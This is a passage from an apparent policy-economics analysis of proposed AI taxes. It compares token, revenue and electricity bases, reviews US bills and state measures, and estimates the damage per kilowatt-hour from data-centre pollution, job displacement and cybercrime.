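Setting the tax as a percentage of price also weakens one of the paper's arguments for taxing tokens. Irwin and colleagues prefer tokens to FLOP because they are a steadier measure of the work AI replaces. If a company halves the compute needed to write 1,000 tokens of website code, a FLOP tax halves too, although the code replaces as much human work as before. A fixed charge per token would stay the same. But competition would probably push the token price down as compute costs fell, and a percentage tax would fall with it.

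According to The AI Daily Brief's summary, David Friedman objects to a fixed charge per token because a million tokens may be spam or valuable legal analysis, and many have nothing to do with work. The same text also takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English, and 10 to 15 times as many in some less common languages, so speakers of those languages would pay more for the same service.

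For a tax aimed at job losses, tokens are probably the best of the five bases, since token use at least rises with the amount of work AI does. But Irwin and colleagues would exempt business customers and tax only final consumers. That would leave most of the AI use that displaces workers untaxed, because employers are the ones who replace staff with AI. For pollution, tokens are a worse base than electricity, because a large model may use far more power per token than a small one.

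### AI revenue

A revenue tax is based on what a company earns from selling AI, a figure taken from the company's own accounts. Lawmakers who want to raise money immediately have a reason to tax revenue rather than profit because, as Ramzanali points out, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Kumaresan (2026) reports in *AI Tax Coming?* that Senator Brian Schatz has drafted a progressive tax on AI companies' revenue.

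Revenue measures what customers pay, which may have little to do with harm. Suppose two companies sell the same service. One runs on clean power, screens out requests for help with cyberattacks and charges $12. The other does neither and charges $10. A 3% revenue tax takes 36 cents from the first and 30 cents from the second.

Companies can avoid a tax on AI revenue by folding an assistant into the price of office software, selling cheaply to a company they own, or using the model themselves. The most detailed attempt to block this is the Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, written for Senator Ron Wyden. It would tax the gross receipts (total sales) of data-centre operators. The largest operators, including those with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, would pay on their actual receipts or an assumed minimum, whichever is greater.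 The minimum would be their costs plus a profit margin.

The rule closes a loophole, but it makes the base an even worse measure of pollution. The assumed minimum includes equipment and electricity costs, so an operator that pays extra for cleaner equipment could owe more tax. The plan also largely exempts assets from before 2024, except those of the biggest operators, although an old server does as much damage per kilowatt-hour as a new one.

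The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Casar introduced in August, would tax a company 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is more. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* summary, the token calculation uses fair market value and the revenue calculation includes certain sales to related companies. The token calculation applies only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. A company that sells $10 billion of AI services would owe $300 million on its revenue. If it also gave away $10 billion worth, its tokens would be worth $20 billion and it would owe $400 million.

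*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Greg Casar's office, says that for open models, the company using the model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. This covers some of the self-hosted use that worries Irwin and colleagues, but an employer could say that it hired fewer people for other reasons.

### Whether to tax AI that businesses use

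The most important economic objection is to taxing AI as an input that businesses use to make something else. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood say governments can reasonably tax a consumer's chatbot subscription but should not tax the AI that a factory or laboratory uses. They rely on Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees's 1971 result that a government raising revenue should avoid changing how businesses produce things.

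Suppose a drug company can test a batch of molecules with $100 of compute or $110 of laboratory work. It picks compute, but a 20% tax raises the compute bill to $120, so the company switches to the laboratory. The government collects nothing, and society uses an extra $10 of labour and materials to get the same result. A tax on the finished drug would have raised money without causing the switch. Economic Forces makes the same argument about weather forecasting and fraud detection, which would become more expensive if compute did.

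The result changes if the $100 of computing also causes $15 of pollution damage. The computing then costs society $115, which makes the laboratory the cheaper method, and a $15 tax leads the company to choose it. This does not necessarily contradict Korinek and Lockwood, who say at the start that they are studying taxes as a way to raise revenue, not to correct externalities, and who include taxing negative externalities in their list of lessons from standard tax theory. Exempting businesses makes sense for a consumption tax but not for a pollution tax, because a data centre's soot does the same damage whoever the customer is.

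Albrecht is sceptical of this justification because he worries that once externalities can justify a tax, everyone will assert whatever externality suits them, good or bad. His worry is a reason to ask for evidence of the harm, and it applies equally to his own suggestion that compute may deserve a subsidy.

Korinek and Lockwood also describe an exception for jobs, from work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. A tax on machines that replace workers could push companies to invent tools that make workers more productive. The tax is worth the lost output only if helping workers through ordinary taxes and benefits is costly, and it stops working once AI has made most labour nearly worthless. The effect is pecuniary because it operates through wages.

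*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, by the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that a compute tax would slow productivity growth, push investment to countries such as Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, and do little to protect tax revenue. It also objects that the tax would address mass unemployment, which ITIF thinks AI is very unlikely to cause.

The last two are about revenue and jobs. ITIF calculates that tax revenue would not decline unless labour's share of income, now about 57%, fell by five percentage points in a single year, whereas it has fallen by about 0.1% a year over the past 73 years. That record reflects earlier technologies, and Irwin and colleagues cite a less comforting precedent from Britain, where wages stagnated between 1790 and 1830 while output per worker grew quickly. Neither finding is relevant to a tax for soot or cybercrime.

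The productivity objection is stronger against a tax that is too high than against one that equals the harm. Relocation is the most serious of the four objections to a corrective tax, because the harm may move elsewhere. Taxing tokens where the customer lives avoids this problem, but taxing electricity or compute where the servers are does not.

Supporters of token taxes also say that the current tax system favours machines over workers. Albrecht agrees, citing the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's point that a company with 1,000 workers pays more tax than one with the same revenue and 1,000 machines. But Albrecht would fix that imbalance before creating a new tax.

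### Where the current rates came from

The table lists the main American proposals and the one tax already in force.

| Measure | What it taxes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's tax (in force since July 2026) | Data-centre electricity | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, up to $600 million a year in total |
| Salinas bill (August 2026) | Data-centre electricity | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour |
| Casar bill (August 2026) | Token value or AI revenue | 2% or 3%, rising with unemployment |
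| Wyden white paper (August 2026) | Data centres' gross receipts | "Low single-digit" |
| Warren's plan (May 2026) | Data-centre energy | None given |
| Cuban's plan (May 2026) | Tokens from commercial providers | Under 50 cents per million |

None of the documents setting out these measures derives its rate from an estimate of damage.

Virginia's rate came out of a budget dispute. Aton (2026), in *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, reports that the state Senate wanted to end a sales-tax exemption for data centres worth nearly $2 billion a year, while the House and the governor wanted to keep it. They compromised on a smaller, temporary tax and kept the exemption. According to BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers*, the state intends to raise $600 million a year. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax would have to apply to about 55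 billion kilowatt-hours a year to raise that much.

The state refunds anything it collects above $600 million, so the tax per kilowatt-hour falls as the industry grows. If data centres used 110 billion kilowatt-hours, they would still pay $600 million in total, or about 0.55 cents per kilowatt-hour. An externality tax would charge the full rate on every kilowatt-hour, so the total would rise with use.

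Even at 1.1 cents, the rate is about a ninth of the average damage that Muller's national figures imply, or just over a quarter if carbon is valued at about $50 a tonne. Virginia's damage may not match these figures, because its power plants differ from the national average and the carbon market covers part of the harm. If Muller's higher figure were right for Virginia and demand were linear, the tax would achieve about a fifth of the possible gain, or about half with the lower carbon value.

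Salinas's proposed tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour is similar in size. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which would be split between conservation, housing, hazardous-waste clean-up, highways and energy projects. Raising that much would require taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours, well below Muller's figure of 250 billion for 2025. Older data or the exemption for small sites may explain the gap.

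*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Casar's rates start at 2% and 3% when unemployment is 5% or less, and climb as it rises. PRIA measures unemployment by U-4, which also counts people who have given up looking for work. A rising rate makes some sense, because people who lose a job when unemployment is high take longer to find another. But unemployment also rises after a banking crisis or an oil shock, and the tax would go up then even if AI had displaced nobody. Casar's office says the money would pay for public jobs and the tax would help offset the advantage companies get from automating, but it gives no calculation of the harm or the advantage.

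Wyden's staff list harms including noise, water use, higher energy prices and "workforce upheaval". They present the tax as new revenue to address these harms and leave the exact rate open. Warren (2026), in *Why We Need to Tax AI*, asks for a "reasonable excise tax" that grows with the size of the data centre, mainly so that families share in the gains.

Digital Today reports that the investor Mark Cuban would tax commercial providers less than 50 cents per million tokens and exempt open models and AI that people run on their own devices. TodayOnChain's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax* adds that he expects the tax to raise $10 billion a year to pay down the federal debt. Raising that much at 50 cents per million would require taxing 20 quadrillion tokens a year.

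Cuban also wants the tax to make AI companies use energy more efficiently, but a charge per token is badly suited to that. A company that halves the electricity behind each token still pays the same tax per token. The charge also raises prices by the largest percentage for the cheapest models, which probably use the least power. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens doubles the price of a model that sells for 50 cents and adds 2% to one that sells for $25.

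Virginia dropped the measure that came closest to a charge on pollution. During the budget dispute, the state Senate proposed a yearly fee on data centres' diesel generators, which Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) put at $35 to $45 per kilowatt, depending on capacity and emission standards. But the fee would not have depended on how long a generator ran. Its highest rate was also only 29% above its lowest, while a dirty diesel generator can emit several times as much as a clean one. In its presentation, the committee estimated revenue of $582 million in the first fiscal year and $1.2 billion in the second.

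## Estimating the damage from data-centre pollution

For pollution, researchers can supply the damage estimate that current tax proposals lack. They trace a data centre's electricity to the power plants that generate it, estimate how the emissions affect people's health and the climate, and put a money value on the harm.

### From electricity to deaths and dollars

Muller starts with a commercial database that lists the power each American data centre uses. A hypothetical site with 50 megawatts of servers might need 65 megawatts in total, including cooling and other overheads. Muller assumes that data centres run at 55% of capacity on average, so over the 8,760 hours in a year the site would use about 313,000 megawatt-hours.

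Muller next estimates emissions by assuming that each site uses the average mix of power in its region of the grid, as defined by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). If a region's plants emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour on average, the site accounts for about 125,000 tonnes. Muller then multiplies the tonnes by the social cost of carbon, which is the estimated money value of all present and future damage from one more tonne. At about $190 a tonne, the site's carbon does $24 million of damage a year.

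Health damage takes more steps. Power plants emit fine particles directly, along with sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides that turn into fine particles in the air, often far downwind. Muller uses a computer model, AP4, to estimate how much the particle level rises in each county. The number of extra deaths there is

population × normal death rate × (1 − e^(−β × rise in particles))

Here β measures how strongly death rates rise with particle levels. Researchers estimate it by following large groups of people for years, as the Harvard Six Cities study did from 1974 to 2009.

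Suppose data centres raise the particle level by 0.05 micrograms per cubic metre in a city of one million adults, 10,000 of whom die in a normal year. The EPA's screening model, COBRA, uses a low and a high value for β, 0.0064 and 0.0113. The low value gives about three extra deaths a year and the high value nearly six. Nobody could identify those deaths in the city's records, so every such figure is a model estimate, not a count.

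Muller puts a price on the deaths using the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Muller uses roughly that figure for people of every age and income. The EPA drew the figure from surveys and from the extra pay that workers get in dangerous jobs.

Across all 2,800 sites, carbon accounts for $20.0 billion of the $24.6 billion total and fine particles for the other $4.6 billion. If each death is valued at $10 million, the $4.6 billion implies about 460 deaths a year. Muller leaves out illness, partly to avoid counting the same person twice, first for a hospital visit and later for a death.

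### What drives the range

Muller's range of $10 billion to $33 billion comes from changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Total damage | Damage per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $24.6 billion | 10 cents |
| Data centres run at 75% of capacity, not 55% | $33.6 billion | 10 cents |
| Particles have a stronger effect on death rates | $30.7 billion | 12 cents |
| A tonne of carbon does about $50 of damage, not $190 | $9.9 billion | 4 cents |

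The top of the range doesn't affect the tax rate, because running data centres harder than Muller assumed raises the total damage but not the damage per kilowatt-hour. The rate therefore ranges from about 4 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, depending mostly on the carbon value, which has changed with official policy. Combining the lower carbon value with the stronger health effect gives about 6 cents.

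The electricity total looks sound. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, used a different database and estimated 230 terawatt-hours for 2025, assuming data centres run at 67% of capacity.

AI's share of the damage is much less certain. Muller's figure of $3.7 billion relies on an International Energy Agency estimate that AI uses about 15% of data-centre energy, which would be less than 1% of American electricity. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts AI at "a few percent" of the country's power use by mid-2026. Even at 2%, AI would use about 90 terawatt-hours and cause roughly $9 billion of damage. Cryptocurrency mining accounts for another fifth of the electricity in Muller's data.

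### Why other estimates differ

*Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that American data centres could cause more than $20 billion of damage a year by 2028. This figure is similar to Muller's, but it covers only health and leaves out carbon. *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from an MIT research centre, also covers only health. It estimates that data centres' electricity demand in 2023 caused 513 deaths from fine particles and 137 from ozone.

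| Estimate | Harms counted | Deaths a year | Damage a year | Per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muller, 2025 | Carbon and fine particles | About 460 | $24.6 billion | 10 cents |
| Muller, 2025, without carbon | Fine particles | About 460 | $4.6 billion | 1.8 cents |
| Han and colleagues, 2023 | Health | 433 | $6.7 billion | 3.8 cents |
| Han and colleagues, 2028, high growth | Health | 1,262 | $20.9 billion | 3.6 cents |

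Han and colleagues project that the damage will triple between 2023 and 2028 because electricity use rises from 176 to 580 terawatt-hours, while the damage per kilowatt-hour hardly changes. In their low-growth case, the damage is $11.7 billion.

Han and colleagues' estimate of health damage per kilowatt-hour is about twice Muller's. They estimate about a third more deaths for the same electricity, and their total is about $15 million per death, compared with Muller's $10 million. Part of the higher total per death comes from illness, because their COBRA model also includes the cost of heart attacks and asthma. A small part of the extra deaths comes from backup diesel generators, which Muller leaves out. Han and colleagues assume that these generators emit 10% of what their permits allow, somewhat more than the 7% that Virginia's generators emitted in 2023. Their power-plant data reflect the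 regulations of May 2018, and they caution that later changes could make a substantial difference.

Chen and colleagues modelled which power plants would run to meet the demand from data centres, rather than using a region's average emissions, then put the emissions through a detailed simulation of atmospheric chemistry. At $10 million per death, their estimate of 650 deaths comes to $6.5 billion, close to Han and colleagues' figure for the same year.

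The three methods give between about 430 and 650 deaths a year, but they agree less closely than the range makes it seem, since Muller's lower figure is for a year with about 40% more electricity use. They also aren't fully independent, because they all rely on the same kind of research into particles and death rates. Still, health damage of 2 to 4 cents per kilowatt-hour seems a fair summary of the three for setting a tax rate.

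### Power plants on the site

These national estimates assume that data centres get their power from the grid, apart from the backup generators. Some AI companies now build their own power plants because a grid connection can take years. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the turbines that power Colossus 2, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The turbines are in Southaven, Mississippi, close to the Tennessee border, and had a capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts by July 2026.

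Satellite data showed that nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometres of the turbines rose by about half between April and July 2026, compared with the same days in the two previous years. It was the most unusual increase at any of 656 urban locations since 2020. From an inventory of the turbines, Qiang and colleagues estimated that they emit about 1,900 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year, causing about 4.4 deaths, valued at $49 million. More than 80% of the estimated deaths occur outside Mississippi, the state that authorised the turbines.

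The estimate also depends on the health model. Muller's AP4 model gives 6.0 deaths, though it assumes the pollution leaves the turbines at ground level. Using a newer study of how particles affect death rates nearly doubles the main estimate, to 8.5. None of these figures includes soot from the turbines, ozone, or direct effects of nitrogen dioxide such as childhood asthma.

Nitrogen oxides from on-site turbines do about 3.6 times as much health damage per megawatt-hour as those from the grid. But when Qiang and colleagues added sulphur dioxide and soot, the total damage from the two was about equal, because the grid still includes coal plants. With catalytic filters on all the turbines, the site would do less health damage than the grid.

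Their figures imply damage of about $26 per kilogram of nitrogen oxides. A turbine without a filter emits 0.46 kilograms per megawatt-hour, which causes 1.2 cents of damage per kilowatt-hour. A turbine with a filter causes 0.1 cents. An electricity tax charges both the same, whereas a charge on nitrogen oxides would save an operator with a filter about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour.

The charge would also need to keep applying to a turbine after it moves. Qiang and colleagues calculate that over 30 years, a filter on a new turbine prevents damage worth about one and a half times its cost, but takes 9 to 10 years to break even. Mississippi and federal rules treat the turbines as temporary equipment that stays for a year or two, so a regulator who counts only the damage prevented during one stay would conclude that the filter isn't worth buying.

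### Average and marginal power plants

Muller's 10 cents is an average over all the power in each region, but the tax should reflect the plants that supply one more kilowatt-hour. When a data centre draws more power, nuclear plants and wind farms usually can't produce more, so the grid operator turns up a gas or coal plant. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) puts typical emissions, including leaked methane, at the equivalent of about 0.40 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour for a gas plant and about 0.95 tonnes for a coal plant. At $190 a tonne, the carbon damage is about 7.6 cents per kilowatt-hour for gas and 18 cents for coal.

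Which power plants supply the extra electricity for data centres depends on the region. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, simulates the power market hour by hour with and without data centres. In New England and California, gas plants supplied almost all the extra power, while in much of the upper Midwest coal supplied a large part. By 2025 data centres were adding 5 to 16 million tons of carbon dioxide a month, depending on how heavily they were used. Kay and colleagues valued this damage at $3 billion to $9.7 billion a year, using $51 a ton. At $190 a ton it would be about $11 billion to $36 billion, a range that includes Muller's $20 billion estimate for carbon.

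Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues use marginal rates for 13 regions. An extra megawatt-hour adds between 0.41 and 0.67 tons of carbon dioxide and between $3.76 and $17.06 of local health damage. For a region in the middle of both ranges, the total damage is about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. Muller's average is therefore a reasonable first guess at the marginal rate, but partly by luck, because two differences offset each other. Extra power emits more carbon than average power, because the average includes nuclear, wind and hydroelectric plants. It does less local damage, probably because gas plants, which emit little sulphur, supply much of the extra power.

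The rate also changes by the hour. *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (Cote and Sun, 2025) simulated a year on the western American grid. Marginal emissions were low and steady in the Pacific Northwest, which relies on hydroelectric power, and often high in the coal-heavy states around the Rocky Mountains. Across the Sunbelt they rose and fell with solar output. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) explains that extra demand may add almost no emissions when a grid has more wind and solar power than it can use. So the right carbon tax might be close to zero at noon and 7.6 cents in the evening, when gas plants take over.

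Han and colleagues simulated a technology company that takes account of these differences when moving work among its 13 American sites, each of which could use up to one and a half times its normal electricity. Sending work wherever carbon emissions were lowest cut carbon by 7% but raised health costs by 3%, because those places often had more people downwind. When the company weighed power prices, health damage and a carbon price of $50 a ton, health costs fell by 25%, carbon by 2% and its power bill by 3%. A tax that covers only carbon could therefore push computing towards places where it harms more people.

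Moving every data centre from a middling region to the cleanest of the 13 would cut carbon emissions by only about a quarter. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues found that growth in the amount of computing explains about 97% of the projected increase in emissions from 2024 to 2030, and changes in location only 3%.

All these marginal rates describe the grid as it is now, but a data centre may run for decades, and utilities will build new plants or keep old ones open to supply it. If a utility builds a gas plant, 7.6 cents is about right for carbon. If it delays closing a coal plant, as Han and colleagues report is already happening in some regions, the figure is closer to 18 cents. If it builds solar farms and batteries that nobody would otherwise have built, the figure is close to zero. An authority setting a rate for ten years would need a forecast of what gets built, which is harder to check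 than a record of which plants ran last year.

### What the tax would be on a chatbot prompt

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the damage from a prompt depends on its electricity use, and published figures vary with what is included. Google, which has an interest in a low number, reports 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot. Epoch AI estimates 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

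A tax should be based on the average energy use per prompt rather than the median, because only the average multiplied by the number of prompts gives the total. If nine prompts use 0.3 watt-hours each and a tenth uses 5.3, the median is 0.3 but the average is 0.8. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled a realistic mix of tasks and found a median of 0.30 watt-hours and an average of 0.80. The most demanding 10% of requests used 58% of the electricity.

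An average prompt of 0.8 watt-hours therefore does about 0.008 cents of damage, or 8 cents per thousand prompts. A hard reasoning problem, at about 5.5 watt-hours, does about 0.05 cents.

These figures cover only the pollution from electricity used to answer the prompt. They leave out model training, chip manufacturing, water and noise, as well as harms unrelated to pollution, such as lost jobs, cybercrime and catastrophic risk. They are probably too low even for electricity. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of 132 published energy estimates, lists only one that fully counts the servers kept idle for busy periods. The task mix in Garland and Heneghan's model is also illustrative, not measured.

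AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more electricity. *TokWatt* estimates that one task delegated to a coding agent uses about 150 watt-hours, with a range of 60 to 290. The agent uses this much because it calls the model many times and rereads its earlier work each time. That electricity causes 1.5 cents of pollution damage, nearly 200 times as much as an average prompt. If a billion people each gave agents ten such tasks a day and also asked some ordinary questions, they would use about 63 gigawatts, and at American damage rates the pollution would cost about $55 billion a year.

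The database can also be used to check Mark Cuban's proposed tax of up to 50 cents per million tokens. One of its estimates is that a model uses 1,950 watt-hours to write a million tokens, 390 to read them for the first time and 39 to reread stored ones. The pollution damage would then be about 20 cents, 4 cents and 0.4 cents respectively. A flat tax of 50 cents would be two and a half times the damage from writing tokens and more than 100 times the damage from rereading them.

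### Subtracting what power plants already pay

Muller's figures don't subtract anything power plants already pay for their pollution, so a tax authority has to deduct those payments from the 10 cents.

The amount to subtract is the permit price multiplied by the emissions of the plant that supplies the extra power. If permits cost $25 a tonne and a gas plant emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, its owner pays $10 per megawatt-hour, or 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Kay and colleagues treat permits as part of a plant's running costs, like fuel, so they raise the wholesale price that data centres pay. The tax on carbon should then fall from 7.6 cents to 6.6 cents. An authority that used the region's average emissions instead would subtract too little wherever nuclear or hydroelectric power lowers the average.

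Carbon payments should be subtracted only for plants that actually make them. Virginia belongs to a regional carbon market, but West Virginia does not, and Han and colleagues point out that West Virginia's coal plants supply data centres in Virginia. When one of those plants provides the extra power, nobody has paid for the carbon, so there is nothing to subtract from its 18 cents. The health part of the tax stays even under a strict carbon cap, because the cap doesn't control whether the plants that run more are upwind of a city.

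The same method applies to permits for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, but not to the cost of filters. An operator who has bought filters might ask to deduct their cost, but the filters have already lowered the tax by cutting emissions, so a deduction would credit the operator for them twice.

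## Estimating the damage from AI use: lost jobs, cybercrime and other harms

Researchers can't trace a layoff or a fraud to AI use the way they can trace a kilowatt-hour to a power plant and the plant's soot to the people who breathe it, because other people's decisions come between the AI and the harm. A manager chooses whom to lay off, and a swindler chooses whom to call. To estimate the damage, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened if people had used a little less AI. The manager might have laid off the worker anyway, and the swindler might have made the call without AI. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the estimate depends heavily on what researchers assume about it.

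### When a layoff harms outsiders

Suppose a firm pays a worker $100 for a task that AI can do for $30. If the firm switches to AI, the worker loses $100 but is free to do other useful work, and the firm saves $70, some of which may reach its customers. The worker's loss may justify severance pay or better benefits, but it is not in itself an externality, because the worker is a party to the employment contract. The layoff creates an externality only if it harms someone else, most likely other firms, which lose customers, or taxpayers.

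Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculate the harm to other firms using a model in which identical firms in one industry each decide what share of their tasks to give to AI. The easiest tasks cost almost nothing to hand over, and each further task costs more. If the cost rises steadily to $100 for the hardest task, a firm that had no effect on its own sales would automate 70% of its tasks, because beyond that point handing over a task would cost more than the $70 it saves.

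But laid-off workers buy less. In the earlier example of five equal firms, each automated task removes $35 of spending from the industry, but the firm that automates loses only $7 of that. It therefore stops when the extra cost reaches $63, at 63% of tasks. If the five firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 and stop at 35%. Their profits would then rise by about $6.10 per task, averaged over all tasks, instead of $2.20. A tax of $28 on each automated task, equal to the loss that falls on the firm's rivals, leads each firm to stop at 35% on its own.

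The firms can't easily reach this result by agreement, because each one gains by breaking the deal and none can see how much its rivals have automated. A universal basic income doesn't change the outcome, because it raises every firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates. The reward for automating one more task stays the same.

The tax equals the wage multiplied by three shares: the share of income that workers spend in the industry, the share of lost sales that falls on rivals, and the share of lost pay that nothing replaces, which is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. The table shows the tax for a $100 task when workers spend half their income in the industry and five firms share the market.

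| Lost pay that new jobs or benefits replace | Tax per automated task |
|---|---|
| 0% | $40 |
| 30% | $28 |
| 60% | $16 |
| 90% | $4 |
| 120% | A subsidy of $8 |

In the last row, displaced workers move to better-paid jobs and spend more than before, so firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers displaced in the past suffered large, lasting earnings losses. They do expect displaced workers to recover more of their lost income as they retrain, which would lower the tax over time.

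The main error in this method is to count lost sales as damage to society, when they are largely a pecuniary effect. The method also ignores that owners spend some of their extra profit. If they spent 20 cents of each dollar saved in the same industry, the lost spending would be $21 per task instead of $35. Both errors make the tax too high. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to an error that makes it too low, which is ignoring that laid-off workers also cut their spending in other industries. That matters most if falling demand leaves people and equipment idle, as in a recession. Without idle resources, an externality tax should probably leave out most of the $28.

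### Lost tax revenue and higher public spending

The case for counting harm to taxpayers is stronger. When a firm lays off a worker, the government loses the tax on the worker's pay and may have to support the worker, and the firm has no reason to consider either cost.

Suppose a call centre pays an agent $50,000 a year and an AI service costs about the same, so a small tax on AI could prevent the layoff. Without the tax, the firm switches to the AI. The agent spends six months out of work, takes a job at $40,000 a year for two years and then earns $50,000 again. Wages are taxed at 30%.

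| Effect on the public budget over two and a half years | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wage tax lost during six months without work | $7,500 |
| Unemployment benefits paid | $10,000 |
| Wage tax lost during two years at lower pay | $6,000 |
| Extra tax from the AI company, its staff and suppliers | −$12,500 |
| Benefits that the employer repays | −$5,000 |
| Net cost to taxpayers | $6,000 |

The fourth row is based on the assumption that a tenth of the $125,000 the firm spends on AI reaches the government as tax it wouldn't otherwise have received. The fifth reflects American unemployment insurance, in which an employer's contributions rise when its former workers claim benefits. The authority should subtract this amount, as it should any harm the seller already pays for. The agent also loses $21,500 in take-home pay and benefits, but that isn't a cost to taxpayers.

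The $6,000 is 4.8% of what the firm spent on AI. If only a tenth of AI sales replace workers, a tax on every sale would average about 0.5%. If the agent instead finds no work for the full two and a half years and still draws only $10,000 in benefits, the net cost rises to $30,000 and the average tax to 2.4%. The estimated tax therefore depends mostly on how long people stay out of work, which gives some support to token taxes that rise with unemployment.

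Most published versions of the lost-revenue argument concern the whole government budget. Korinek and Lockwood report that payroll taxes bring in about 36% of US federal revenue and individual income taxes about 49%, and that only about a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income. If labour income is taxed at 40% and capital income at 20%, moving 5% of national income from workers to owners costs the government 1% of national income.

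*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how AI automation would affect government deficits in the European Union. In its main scenario, AI takes over an additional 5% of tasks in private business and 2.5% in public services such as health care and education. The economy grows by 12%, but the government deficit, excluding interest payments, rises by nearly 1% of GDP. Almost all of the increase comes from income shifting from labour to capital, which is taxed less. The increase in each country depends mainly on how much more it taxes labour than capital. Luxembourg and the Netherlands, for example, face less than a third of the increase that Slovakia and Greece do.

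The result depends on what governments do with the growth. Bastani and colleagues assume that public services expand as people get richer and want more of them. If governments instead kept services at today's level, the deficit would fall by 1.5% of output. Services could grow by 7.3% without worsening the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%.

ITIF calculates that tax revenue would drop only if labour's share of income fell far faster than it ever has. Bastani and colleagues agree that revenue would grow, but find that it would grow more slowly than the economy, while spending on services would grow as fast as the economy. ITIF also argues that past falls in labour's share had little to do with machines, because the income went to housing and self-employment. This is a fair reason not to treat the past trend as evidence about automation, but it is little help in predicting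 what AI will do.

But a wider deficit is a poor measure of harm. If income moves from a worker to a shareholder who pays less tax, the shareholder gains what the treasury loses. Society loses only when the tax difference leads a firm to choose a method that uses more resources. In the call-centre example, the firm replaces the agent with AI that costs the full $50,000, though the agent's time may be worth much less than that to the agent. Bastani and colleagues leave out unemployment, the largest cost in that example, because their model assumes everyone stays in work. It also assumes that cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. If governments tied benefits to prices or wages instead, as many do, the savings could cancel the whole increase in the deficit. An authority that based a tax rate directly on a budget forecast like this one would probably set the rate too high.

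Counting layoffs has the opposite weakness, because much of the lost work never appears as a layoff. Wamhoff and colleagues give the example of a law firm that starts using AI and hires fewer new lawyers. Jobs would also be missed if a new company never employed people for the work. But some firms that blame AI for layoffs may instead be responding to a recession or moving work abroad.

Changing how companies deduct their expenses may be a more direct remedy for part of the problem. Wamhoff and colleagues point out that a company that buys a $500,000 machine can deduct the whole cost from its taxable income in the first year, while a company that pays an employee $500,000 over ten years has to spread the deduction over that period. Ending this difference would remove one artificial reason to replace people, without requiring an estimate of which layoffs AI caused.

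There is also a case for taxing AI even without an externality. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that such a tax becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones. This argument is about how the tax system affects people's willingness to do particular kinds of work, so a rate based on it should not be added to an externality tax as if it measured more damage.

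### How much cybercrime AI causes

For cybercrime, the calculation requires the total loss, the share of it that would not have happened without AI, and how much that loss changes when people use one more unit of whatever the government taxes.

Total losses from internet crime and fraud are uncertain because most victims don't report them. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime complaints in 2025, up 26% from 2024. The Federal Trade Commission counted $15.9 billion in losses from fraud reported to it, according to *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report* (Apetrei, 2026). The two totals can't be added because the same victim may have reported to both agencies.

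The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) multiplies the FBI total by 7.1 to reach $148.2 billion. The multiplier comes from a 2017 government survey in which only about 14% of fraud victims reported to law enforcement. People who lose a lot are probably more likely to report, so the share of dollars reported is probably higher than the share of victims who report. If 14 victims lost $20,000 each and reported it, and 86 lost $1,000 each and didn't, the true total would be only 1.3 times the reported one. The $148.2 billion is therefore probably too high, although the FBI centre does not receive every case that victims take to the police.

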